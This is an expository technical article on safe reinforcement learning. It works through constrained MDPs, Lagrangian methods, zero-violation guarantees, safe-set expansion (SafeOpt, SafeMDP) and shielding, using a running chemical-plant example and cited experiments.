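Over 1,000 batches this policy cracks about ten vessels, and the chance that it cracks none is less than 1 in 20,000. It satisfies the constraint exactly, and would even if every crack killed an operator. An owner who wanted at most a 1% chance of any crack in 1,000 batches would need a budget of about 0.00001.

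When costs build up over an episode, the average can also hide a few very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded the costs of several algorithms learning to steer a simulated car to a goal. One had an average cost of only 1.02 and zero cost in at least 90% of its episodes, but the worst 1% had costs of 39 or more.

### A price that rises with each violation

Many practical algorithms turn the budget back into a price. They add a multiplier λ, which is never negative, and look for the policy that maximises the Lagrangian

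$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\bigl(d-J_c(\pi)\bigr),$$

where J_r and J_c are the policy's expected total reward and cost. The algorithm raises λ when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

In the batch example, the two methods are equally attractive when λ is 800, because the fast method's extra 40 in reward then equals 5% of 800. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes after each batch by 100 times the difference between the cost and the budget. A crack then raises λ by 99, and a batch without one lowers it by 1. Even if the controller always picks the method that is truly better at the current λ, it takes about ten cracks over some 200 batches for λ to reach 800, while the budget allows only two cracks in that time.

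After that, λ hovers around 800. The controller runs about 20 fast batches until a vessel cracks, then about 80 gentle ones while λ falls back. The average risk over each cycle matches the limit, but each fast batch carries five times that limit.

Real learners behave similarly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to a multiplier that overshoots and oscillates. The standard update responds only to the accumulated excess cost, so they added terms for the current excess and for how fast it is changing. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation further with another technique from control engineering, but was tested only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network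 for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier.

### Three promises about safety

Researchers call algorithms "safe" on the strength of quite different promises. With π_k for the policy in episode k, the main ones are:

- **A safe final policy.** The policy that comes out of training stays within the budget, whatever happened along the way.
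- **A bounded total of violations.** The sum of all the amounts by which J_c(π_k) exceeds d stays below a fixed number, however many episodes the agent runs.
- **No violation during learning.** With high probability, J_c(π_k) is at most d in every episode, including the first.

Lagrangian methods have usually guaranteed only a safe final policy. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains that the existing guarantees let an unusually safe episode cancel an unsafe one. In the batch example, 20 fast batches exceed the budget by 0.04 each and 80 gentle ones fall short of it by 0.01 each, so the net violation is zero. Without cancellation, the total violation grows by 0.8 each cycle. The paper gives the first proof that a Lagrangian method can learn well without cancellation, in the sense that its total violation grows more slowly than the number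 of episodes.

What a bound on violation guarantees also depends on how violation is measured. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, add up the differences between cost and budget and then check whether the total is positive, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, count only the excesses, on the grounds that avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. Counting only the excesses is clearly the right measure for catastrophes.

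An algorithm that never violates the limit can still cause catastrophes, because the limit applies to expected harm. For example, the policy that cracks ten vessels in 1,000 batches stays within its limit.

### Why learners usually break the limit first

An agent with no prior knowledge cannot be guaranteed to stay within the budget, because any action it takes in the first episode may exceed it. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay within the budget and drive its average regret to zero, even in a simple slot-machine problem.

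This problem is worse when harm is rare. A controller that tries the fast method has a 36% chance of seeing no crack in the first 20 batches, and might then treat the method as safe. A much longer trial would almost certainly reveal the danger, but only by cracking vessels.

If the agent knows that some policy stays strictly below the budget, but not which one, it can still keep the total violation bounded. Liu and colleagues do this by tightening the budget at first and relaxing it as the estimates improve. Stradi and colleagues have the agent search for a strictly safe policy, exceeding the budget as it does so. Once it finds one, it switches to a safe algorithm. The search takes a bounded number of episodes, but the bound contains the factor 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy stays under the budget. In the batch example ρ is 0.01, so this factor alone is 100 million.

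### What zero violation requires

To guarantee zero violation, Liu and colleagues and Stradi and colleagues both assume that the agent starts with a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and that it knows this cost. They also assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode and observes the cost of every step. Stradi and colleagues consider the known policy a mild assumption, since many real systems have a "do-nothing" option that breaks no constraint. The assumption is plausible for an industrial plant with a familiar operating setting, but less so for an aircraft in flight.

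The known policy makes learning possible by leaving part of the budget unused. In the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, the agent decides at random, before each episode, whether to follow the known policy or a policy that looks promising but may be unsafe. If the known policy costs β and the pessimistic estimate for the promising one is w, which is over the budget, the agent follows the promising policy with probability

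$$\frac{d-\beta}{w-\beta}.$$

The gentle method has β = 0. At the start the controller has no data on the fast method, so w must be set to 1, the value for certain cracking, and the controller tries the fast method in 1% of batches. If every vessel did crack, the expected harm would be exactly 0.01. As evidence accumulates and w falls towards the true value of 0.05, the controller uses the fast method more often, up to one batch in five.

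This is forced exploration at a rate set by the harm budget. It can correct false pessimism, but only by taking the feared action. No cleverer rule can do much better, by the two-worlds argument. Suppose a new method ruins either every vessel or none, and the controller can find out which only by trying it. The controller can try it with probability at most 0.01 per batch if it is to stay within the budget when the method is ruinous. The same limit applies when the method is harmless, so the controller waits at least 100 batches on average to find out.

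The original plant has one vessel and no resets, so its whole lifetime is a single episode. A budget of 0.01 then allows at most a 1% chance of ever using setting B, so a falsely pessimistic controller in a good plant has at least a 99% chance of running A forever.

These algorithms cannot work with a harm budget of zero. Harm cannot be negative, so no policy can be strictly below that budget, and the formula gives a new policy no chance of a trial.

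A known policy that uses up most of the budget causes a similar difficulty. If it cracked 0.9% of vessels, the controller could try an unknown method in only about one batch in a thousand. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, work out how much this slows learning. Their algorithm first uses the small margin m of the known policy to find a policy with a larger one, then explores from there. Over T episodes its regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

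$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho}+\frac{1}{m\rho},$$

and they prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on this dependence. A small starting margin thus imposes a one-time delay, while the largest available margin limits learning throughout.

### Safe exploration from a prior policy

These guarantees cover problems with a limited number of states, so they don't apply to most robots. SOOPER, an algorithm from Wendl and colleagues, extends the idea of a known safe policy to continuous movement and camera images.

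It starts from a prior policy, a cautious way of doing the task that engineers train in a simulator or on recorded data. This policy has to stay within the budget in every version of the environment consistent with what the engineers know at the start.

The agent also learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks trained on the same data. The agent treats the model as uncertain where the networks' predictions disagree.

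Before each action, the agent tests whether it could still hand control to the prior policy afterwards and stay within the budget. It goes ahead only if

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^{i}c_i+\gamma^{t}Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The sum is the cost so far in this episode. Q is the predicted cost of taking the action now and following the prior policy for the rest of the episode, plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty at each step. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the predicted further cost is 3 and the penalty is 2, the total is 9, which is within the budget, so the agent takes the action. If the penalty is 4, the total is 11, and the prior policy takes over until the episode ends.

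Between episodes, the agent practises inside its own model, where it can try dangerous behaviour without causing harm. A practice run ends as soon as an action fails the test, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely earn more without it. A bonus for uncertain situations steers it towards places where new data would improve the model.

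Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove a regret bound under which the agent's average performance approaches that of the best policy within the limit, as long as the environment is regular enough to be learned from limited data. Both results assume a safe prior policy, smooth dynamics, a model whose error bars contain the truth, and resets between episodes. The open problems they list include learning from a single run without resets and handling limits on the probability of reaching particular states.

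The experiments cover five simulated tasks whose dynamics differ from those used to train the prior policy. Each task was run with five random seeds, and harm was averaged over 128 trajectories. SOOPER stayed within the harm limit throughout training on all five tasks, and matched or outperformed every competing algorithm that also did so. In a separate navigation task, it improved on a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded steps.

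The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. After training on the track, the car earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and its average harm stayed within the limit throughout.

These are strong results for average cost, but they provide little evidence about catastrophe. An average within the budget doesn't rule out a few bad runs, and the collisions are recoverable because someone can put a model car back on the track. The cost also depends on the impact's energy, so gently touching a tyre counts for less than smashing into it.

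### What the agent can come to permit

SOOPER can correct some false pessimism without first taking the action it fears. As data from permitted actions improve the model, the uncertainty penalty shrinks, and actions that once failed the test begin to pass. In one simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues started the agent from three prior policies with different degrees of caution. It reached optimal performance from all three while staying within the budget. The correction works because the environment is smooth, so what the car does at one speed is informative about slightly higher speeds. (Methods that certify actions from their neighbours develop this idea further.)

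Even with a perfect model, the test excludes some harmless behaviour that leads to states the prior policy can't handle safely. A skilled driver may take a bend fast and safely, while a cautious driver who took over halfway round would skid. The test rejects the fast approach because it is based on what would happen if the cautious driver took over. Wendl and colleagues rule this out in their main theorem by assuming that the prior policy is at least as safe as the best policy from every state. Without that assumption, they expect the agent to find only the best policy it can reach while keeping a safe handover available.

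Other behaviour stays excluded because the learner never gets data relevant to it. The convergence proof avoids this case by assuming that the prior policy adds random noise to its actions, which gives it some chance of choosing any possible action, or one arbitrarily close to it. This reintroduces forced exploration in the policy that is supposed to be safe. The regret bound is also useful only if the noise is large. For a single control that runs from −1 to 1, the bound contains a factor of about 3,000 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and more than 10^86 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

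*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) studies learning without such trials, where every action must itself be safe with high probability. It proves that if the results of the permitted actions reveal nothing about the others, a safe learner can never try the others and loses at least a fixed amount in every round. This happens in the original plant, because a prior policy that always runs A never shrinks the penalty on B.

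## Extending a set of actions known to be safe

The original plant has only two settings, so running A reveals nothing about B. Many machines have a dial instead, and neighbouring settings usually produce similar results. A vessel that easily withstands one pressure will probably withstand a slightly higher one. If the controller can measure the vessel's spare strength, it can start from a setting known to be safe and work up, trying a new setting only when its measurements imply that the setting is safe too.

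### The Lipschitz rule

Let f(x) be the safety margin at setting x, read from a strain gauge on the vessel wall. The vessel cracks if the margin falls below 0. The controller also needs a limit on how fast the margin can change along the dial. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for any two settings x and y

$$f(y)\ge f(x)-L\,|x-y|.$$

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous, and L its Lipschitz constant.

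Suppose L is 2 and the gauge reads 1 at setting 0. The margin must then be at least 0.4 at setting 0.3 and at least 0 at setting 0.5, so every setting up to 0.5 is known to be safe. The controller moves to 0.5, where the gauge reads 0.6, which extends the known safe range by 0.3, to 0.8. At 0.8 the gauge reads 0. The expansion stops there because the vessel is at its limit and no higher setting is known to be safe.

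The rule can correct false pessimism about an action without trying it. If the controller had wrongly predicted that setting 0.7 would crack the vessel, the reading at 0.5 would disprove this, because that reading guarantees a margin of at least 0.2 at 0.7. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply here, because strong and weak vessels give different readings as the controller raises the setting.

The method needs a graded measurement of the safety margin, because knowing only whether the vessel has cracked doesn't tell the controller how close it came. The margin also has to change gradually, so the method would fail on a brittle vessel that shows no strain until it shatters. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that nobody can guarantee safe exploration without prior knowledge, for instance if safety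 can change abruptly between neighbouring states.

### Confidence bounds instead of exact readings

Real gauges are noisy, so one reading doesn't give the exact margin. The SafeOpt algorithm, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, replaces the single reading with a confidence interval. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Given the readings so far, the Gaussian process supplies an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting. The deviation is small near settings the controller has measured and large far away from them. The interval at each setting is

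$$\mu(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where a larger β makes the interval wider and the algorithm more cautious. SafeOpt then applies the Lipschitz rule to the lower end of the interval. If the margin at setting 0 lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and L is 2, the rule certifies settings up to 0.35. Repeated readings narrow the interval, and if the true margin is 1, the certified range grows towards 0.5.

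In SafeOpt, a certified setting is worth measuring if it might be the best one or if a good reading there might certify new settings. Among the settings that meet either condition, the algorithm measures the most uncertain one. The second condition matters because settings at the edge of the safe set often look mediocre. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that always picks the most promising certified setting. It was safe too, but it sometimes left the edge unmeasured and got stuck at a suboptimal setting.

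With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action and, after a finite number of measurements, finds an action close to the best it can safely reach. The proof of this assumes a non-empty set of safe starting actions, a correct Lipschitz constant L and a correct bound on how irregular the function can be. Newer versions such as *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still need the starting set.

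After testing SafeOpt on randomly generated functions, Sui and colleagues ran two experiments on existing data. In one, SafeOpt recommended films while trying to avoid any that the user would rate below average. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, its first four recommendations were all safe, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule made an unsafe one on its fourth try (*So I Married an Axe Murderer*). The other experiment concerned electrical stimulation of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad electrode configurations are often painful. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the configurations it could reach, while the standard algorithm soon chose an unsafe one.

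### Being able to return

SafeOpt can move directly from any setting to any other that it has certified as safe. But a rover has to travel between places, and a harmless place may have no way out. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define safety as the ability to return. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if an agent following it, when recalled at a random time, can get back to its starting point with probability at least δ. Their example is a skier who avoids a valley with no lift.

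A list of safe states is not enough, because safety also depends on the policy the agent follows. Two policies can pass through the same state, yet one keeps a good chance of returning while the other keeps repeating an action with a 10% chance of a dead end until it gets trapped. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either. If the route home is equally likely to be the upper or the lower path, and the agent can't tell which, it has no return plan it can rely on.

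Finding out whether a safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps and measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
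| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no return requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, less cautious rovers learned more, but a 70% chance of return is hardly acceptable for an expensive rover. Requiring a 100% chance of return made exploration impossible. These probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs about the terrain, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those beliefs.

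The SafeMDP algorithm combines the return requirement with SafeOpt. It adds a state to the safe set only if measurements elsewhere certify it as safe, the agent can reach it from the current set, and the agent can get back through certified states. The agent must know in advance exactly where each move leads, with no random outcomes, so only the safety of each state is unknown. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if the smoothness bound is also correct, the agent will with high probability explore everything it can safely reach without entering an unsafe state.

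SafeMDP was tested on a map of a Martian area measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version that ignored whether the rover could return soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also attempted an unsafe move.

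In the test, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 throughout instead of using the cautious intervals from the proof. This setting is meant to make each step safe with high probability, but not the entire run. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, a run of 525 steps would end in disaster about 41% of the time. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this approach to moves with random outcomes, again adding new states only if the agent can return safely to the current set.

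### Growing a safe set and then certifying it

All of these methods except the one from Moldovan and Abbeel certify states by their measured safety. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, instead look for a set of states that the agent can avoid leaving, using data on where its actions have led. From any state in such a set, called a probabilistic controlled invariant set, the agent can choose actions that keep it inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

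The search starts with every state the designer considers acceptable. For each one, the algorithm estimates the best available chance of staying in the set and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose N is 1 and ε is 0.05. A state with an estimated chance of 0.98 and a penalty of 0.02 passes, because 0.96 exceeds 1 − ε, or 0.95. With a penalty of 0.05 it fails, and the algorithm removes it. Removing one state can make others fail, because their safe actions may have led to it, so the algorithm repeats the check until every remaining state passes.

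The set that survives is only a candidate. The algorithm chose it because it looked safe in the data, and some of its states may look safe by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore split the work into two phases:

1. In the grow phase, the agent explores within the current safe set, and the algorithm uses the resulting data to propose a new one.
2. In the certify phase, the algorithm checks the proposed set once against fresh data from independent runs. It adopts the set only if every state passes.

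A set that passes has the stated safety property with a confidence the designer chooses in advance. The proof requires the certifying runs to follow a fixed policy that does not depend on the current safe set or on what the agent has learned. In a dangerous plant, that policy would have to be safe for some other reason, such as staying within the initial safe set. The scheme also needs a known set of features that describe how actions change the state, and fresh starts for the certifying runs, which the original plant does not allow.

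The experiment used a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A run was fully safe if the car stayed within set limits on position and speed for all 4,000 training steps. Hashimoto and colleagues tested two common learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each. Both explored by the epsilon-greedy rule but could take only actions in the safe set.

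| Learner | Fully safe runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with safe set | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA alone | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with safe set | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Hashimoto and colleagues attribute SARSA's drop to caution, because the car has to gather speed and the safe set restricts actions near its boundary. The safety results are a clear improvement, but 30 safe runs out of 30 are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The experiment also used a hand-tuned confidence setting instead of the one in the theory.

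Even a correct certificate covers only N steps at a time. With N at 100 and ε at 0.01, the agent has at least a 99% chance of staying inside for the first 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the guaranteed chance falls to about 37%.

### Safe actions beyond an unsafe region

Suppose the dial is safe from 0 to 0.8 and from 1.2 to 2, but every setting in between cracks the vessel. The most productive setting is 1.5. The Lipschitz rule will never certify 1.5 from readings in the lower range. It would need a reading of at least L × (1.5 − x) at some setting x in that range, which would also guarantee a margin of at least 0.5L at setting 1. But setting 1 is unsafe, so no such reading can occur if L is correct.

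Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best action an agent can reach by starting from the initial set and repeatedly adding certified actions, rather than with the best action overall. An agent can meet this standard and still be wrong about setting 1.5 forever. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to communication networks, describes a search that ends when it can find no new safe points or no possible improvement. When the search runs out of new safe points, a better one may still lie further away.

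A second control sometimes lets the controller get past the gap. If lowering the temperature makes setting 1 safe, the controller can cool the plant, move the dial past the gap and then warm the plant, provided that each step can be certified as safe. SafeMDP's rover explored the ground around the crater in a similar way. More starting points also help, since one known safe setting above 1.2 would let the controller explore the upper range.

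*GoSafe* (2021) notes that SafeOpt is guaranteed to find only the best option connected to its initial safe set. GoSafe, which is designed for robots, uses a backup controller. But a backup that takes over during a trial helps only if there is still time to prevent the harm, and in the original plant the first use of B is already irreversible.

### When the smoothness bound is wrong

An L that is too low can cause the harm the method is meant to prevent. If the margin really falls by 4 per unit of distance, a reading of 1 at setting 0 guarantees safety only up to 0.25. A controller that uses an L of 2 would go straight to 0.5, where the margin is −1, and crack the vessel.

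If the dial moves smoothly and the readings are exact, setting L too high may only slow the controller down. Suppose the margin is 1 at setting 0 and falls by 1 per unit. With an L of 2, the controller needs 7 readings to certify settings up to 0.99, and with an L of 10 it needs 44. But if the dial moves in steps of 0.2, the controller can take the next step only when its reading is at least 0.2L, which is 0.4 when L is 2 and 2 when L is 10. When L is 10, the reading of 1 at setting 0 is too low for the controller to take the first step, so it never certifies the other safe settings.

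SafeOpt's other bound, on how irregular the function can be, poses a similar problem. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested SafeOpt on 100 artificial functions for which the correct bound was 10, with 10,000 runs per function. They also tested the common shortcut of fixing the width of the intervals, and their own algorithm, LoSBO, which drops the irregularity bound and relies on L and a limit on the size of measurement errors.

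| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe action | Unsafe runs on the worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed-width shortcut | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| SafeOpt, bound of 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| SafeOpt, bound of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, bound of 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

Almost a third of runs got stuck at the start even with the correct bound, and more than two thirds did when the bound was doubled. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this bound from the information engineers usually have. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as they depend on this bound.

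LoSBO's results look much better, and its guarantee holds with certainty if its assumptions are true. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide where to measure, so a poor model can waste measurements but can't make an unsafe setting look safe. Engineers are also more likely to know a limit on how quickly a physical quantity can change. But in the experiment, Fiedler and colleagues calculated this limit, L, from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown.

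A controller can't safely find L by trial either. In the first example, the margin fell from 1 to 0.6 between settings 0 and 0.5, a rate of only 0.8 per unit. A controller that used this rate as L would have certified every setting up to 1.25 as safe, although the vessel reaches its limit at 0.8. Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating L this way because every measurement used for the estimate must be safe.

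*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the irregularity bound from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm, but describes L as similarly difficult to estimate. Any such estimate must assume something about the settings that the controller has not measured. On the stepped dial, a controller with an L of 10 only ever gets readings at setting 0, so it can't discover that the true rate of change is much lower.

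## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A controller that raises its dial step by step has to take measurements to find each new safe setting. If engineers can describe in advance where every action may lead, a program can compute the safe actions before the controller starts. A shield is a program that uses such a description to block dangerous actions before the learning agent carries them out. A human supervisor can also do this job. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 2018 with *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

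### From a safety rule to a set of permitted actions

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The designer writes down a safety rule, such as "the vessel never cracks", and a model of the environment. The model lists the states, the actions and the probability of each transition, and can leave out whatever has no bearing on the rule.
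2. For every action in every state, a program computes the risk, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.
3. The actions whose risk is within a chosen limit form the permitted set for that state.
4. During training and afterwards, the shield looks up the current state, and the learner chooses among the permitted actions.

Suppose the plant's vessel is either cool or hot. A slow run keeps a cool vessel cool, and a fast run makes it hot. In a hot vessel, a slow run has a 2% chance of causing a crack and otherwise cools the vessel. A fast run has a 10% chance of causing a crack and otherwise leaves the vessel hot. The risks are then as follows:

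| Vessel | Run | Risk of a crack |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | Slow | 0% |
| Cool | Fast | 2% |
| Hot | Slow | 2% |
| Hot | Fast | 11.8% |

A fast run never cracks a cool vessel directly. Its 2% risk comes from the next run, because every way of continuing from a hot vessel is at least that dangerous. A shield that checked only one step ahead would miss this risk.

The original kind of shield permits only actions with no risk, so in this plant it would permit only slow runs and the vessel would never get hot. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this kind has two strong guarantees. An agent that starts in a safe state never breaks the rule, and the shield never interferes with an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway. But in many environments most actions have at least a tiny chance of leading to harm, so the shield blocks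 most of them.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces dangerous ones with safer ones. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that its corrections may bias what the agent learns.

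### Accepting a small risk

Probabilistic shields permit some risky actions. An early version, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available. In tests with Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, shielded learners broke the safety rule less often than unshielded ones and performed better. But the paper warns that a shield may restrict exploration and so lead to worse policies.

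Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed limit θ and a look-ahead of h steps. Let P_h(s, a) be the probability of staying safe for h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits the actions

$$\{a : P_h(s,a)\ge 1-\theta\}.$$

A program computes these probabilities backwards, starting with the last step:

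$$P_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}P_{h-1}(s',a'),$$

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under a, and unsafe states count as 0. With θ at 0.05 and a look-ahead of at least two steps, the plant's shield permits both kinds of run when the vessel is cool but only slow runs when it is hot.

An unlucky agent can still reach a state where no action meets the limit. Suppose the vessel overheats, and emergency cooling has a risk of 8%, a slow run 8.5% and a fast run 15%. The shield has to permit something, so it permits the safest action and any others whose risk is within a small margin κ of the lowest. With κ at 0.01, the controller may choose emergency cooling or a slow run. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has a stricter fallback that permits only the safest action, or several if they tie.

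Shields can work very well when the model is accurate. Pranger and Könighofer tested a shield in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal along a slippery cliff above lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents soon learned to reach the goal and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another grid, where the agent had to get past an adversary, they used a shield that assumed the adversary's worst-case moves and allowed no risk. The shielded agent learned to avoid capture, and the unshielded one never did.

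In both tests, software generated the shield's model from the environment, so the model matched the environment exactly. Engineers who shield a real machine have to build the model themselves, which Pranger and Könighofer call a formidable challenge. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe shielding as a way to ensure provable safety, but the proof applies only to the model. If the engineers leave out a way the vessel can crack, the shield offers no protection against it.

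### Small permitted risks can add up

Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk. In the plant, the shield with a 5% limit permits a fast run whenever the vessel is cool, because that run's risk is 2%. A controller that alternates fast and slow runs takes this risk again in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the vessel has a 13% chance of being intact, although the shield approved every action. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the calculation assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible after the present step, but this controller keeps returning to fast runs.

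Heck and colleagues prove that in some environments no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without restricting the agent more than the limit requires. Suppose a supplier delivers one of two raw materials, each with probability 1/2. With either material, the controller can choose a safe setting or an unsafe one that is certain to crack the vessel, and the owner accepts a total risk of 50%. A controller that picks the unsafe setting for only one of the materials is within the limit, whichever material it is. A shield that allows every such controller must therefore allow the unsafe setting for both materials, but a controller that picks it for both is certain to crack the vessel.

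When the first material arrives and the controller picks the ruinous setting, the shield cannot tell what the controller would have done with the second. If the shield blocks the choice, it interferes with a controller that stays within the limit by picking the ruinous setting only for the first material. If it permits the choice, it must block the ruinous setting for the second material, which interferes with the acceptable controller that picks that setting only for the second.

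Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that are safe but less permissive than one might like. Such a shield first permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a record of the choices an agent tried to make and permits each one if, with that choice added, even the riskiest policy the shield allows stays within the limit.

Heck and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety and had a 24% chance of crashing, above the 20% limit. A zero-risk shield permitted only about 21% of the drone's choices. A shield that compared each action with the safest one permitted everything, so the risk stayed at 24%. Their shield permitted about 66% of choices and brought the risk down to 20%. It can also be built up during operation, but it must block a new choice the first time and permit it only from the next episode on, because they show that updating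 the shield mid-episode can let unsafe policies through. Their method requires full knowledge of the MDP.

Another solution is to make the agent allocate its risk in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a violation budget, which is the maximum probability of breaking the rule that the agent is still allowed. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the action only if the average of these budgets is no larger than the current budget.

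With a total risk budget of 5%, the plant controller can make a fast run and then a slow one. If the vessel survives, about 3.1% of the budget is left. After a second fast and slow run, about 1.1% is left. A third fast run would need 2%, so the shield blocks it, although the controller could choose at random and make the run with a probability of about one half. The total risk then stays within 5%, however long the plant operates.

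In the example with two materials, the controller has to assign its budget before the delivery arrives. It can give 100% to one material and 0% to the other, and the shield can then use this split to determine which ruinous choice to permit. The impossibility proof doesn't cover this arrangement because it concerns shields whose only input is the agent's choices so far.

### When the probabilities are unknown

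These guarantees are of little use to a learner that doesn't yet know the transition probabilities. An earlier method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives strict guarantees, but only if the designer knows all the transition probabilities that matter for safety. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) instead learned a model from the agent's exploration and built shields from it.

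The probabilities in a learned model are estimates, and an estimate from few trials can be badly wrong. Many methods therefore give each probability an interval. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action because the risk could be as high as 30%, while an optimistic shield permits it because the risk could be as low as 10%.

In the original plant, the interval for the risk of setting B runs from 0% to 100%. A robust shield blocks B in both good and bad plants, and an optimistic shield permits it in both, so the two-worlds argument applies to both shields.

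If harm is only occasional, data can narrow the interval, but a robust shield needs a lot of it. Even if an action is harmless, a standard 95% interval for its risk still reaches about 31% after 10 trials. It takes 72 harmless trials to bring the upper end below 5%. Until then, a robust shield with a 5% limit blocks the action, which prevents the trials needed to show that its risk is below the limit.

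Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues get these data by sampling every action in every state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times. They then build a robust shield and prove that every policy it accepts is safe if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, a condition they set to hold with 95% confidence. In their experiments, shields built from single best estimates often missed the safety target when samples were few. The robust shields met it, but rewards were lower until there were more data. In one version of Pac-Man, they could not build a robust shield from the smaller samples because no policy was safe enough in the worst case.

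Each run was tested on only 15 episodes, too few to reveal rare failures, so the case for these shields rests mainly on the proof. The proof also requires knowledge that samples cannot supply, because no number of harmless trials can show that a crack is impossible. The designer must know either which transitions can happen or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, then 368 harmless trials of an action are enough to rule out a crack at the same 95% level.

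### A shield that learns along with the agent

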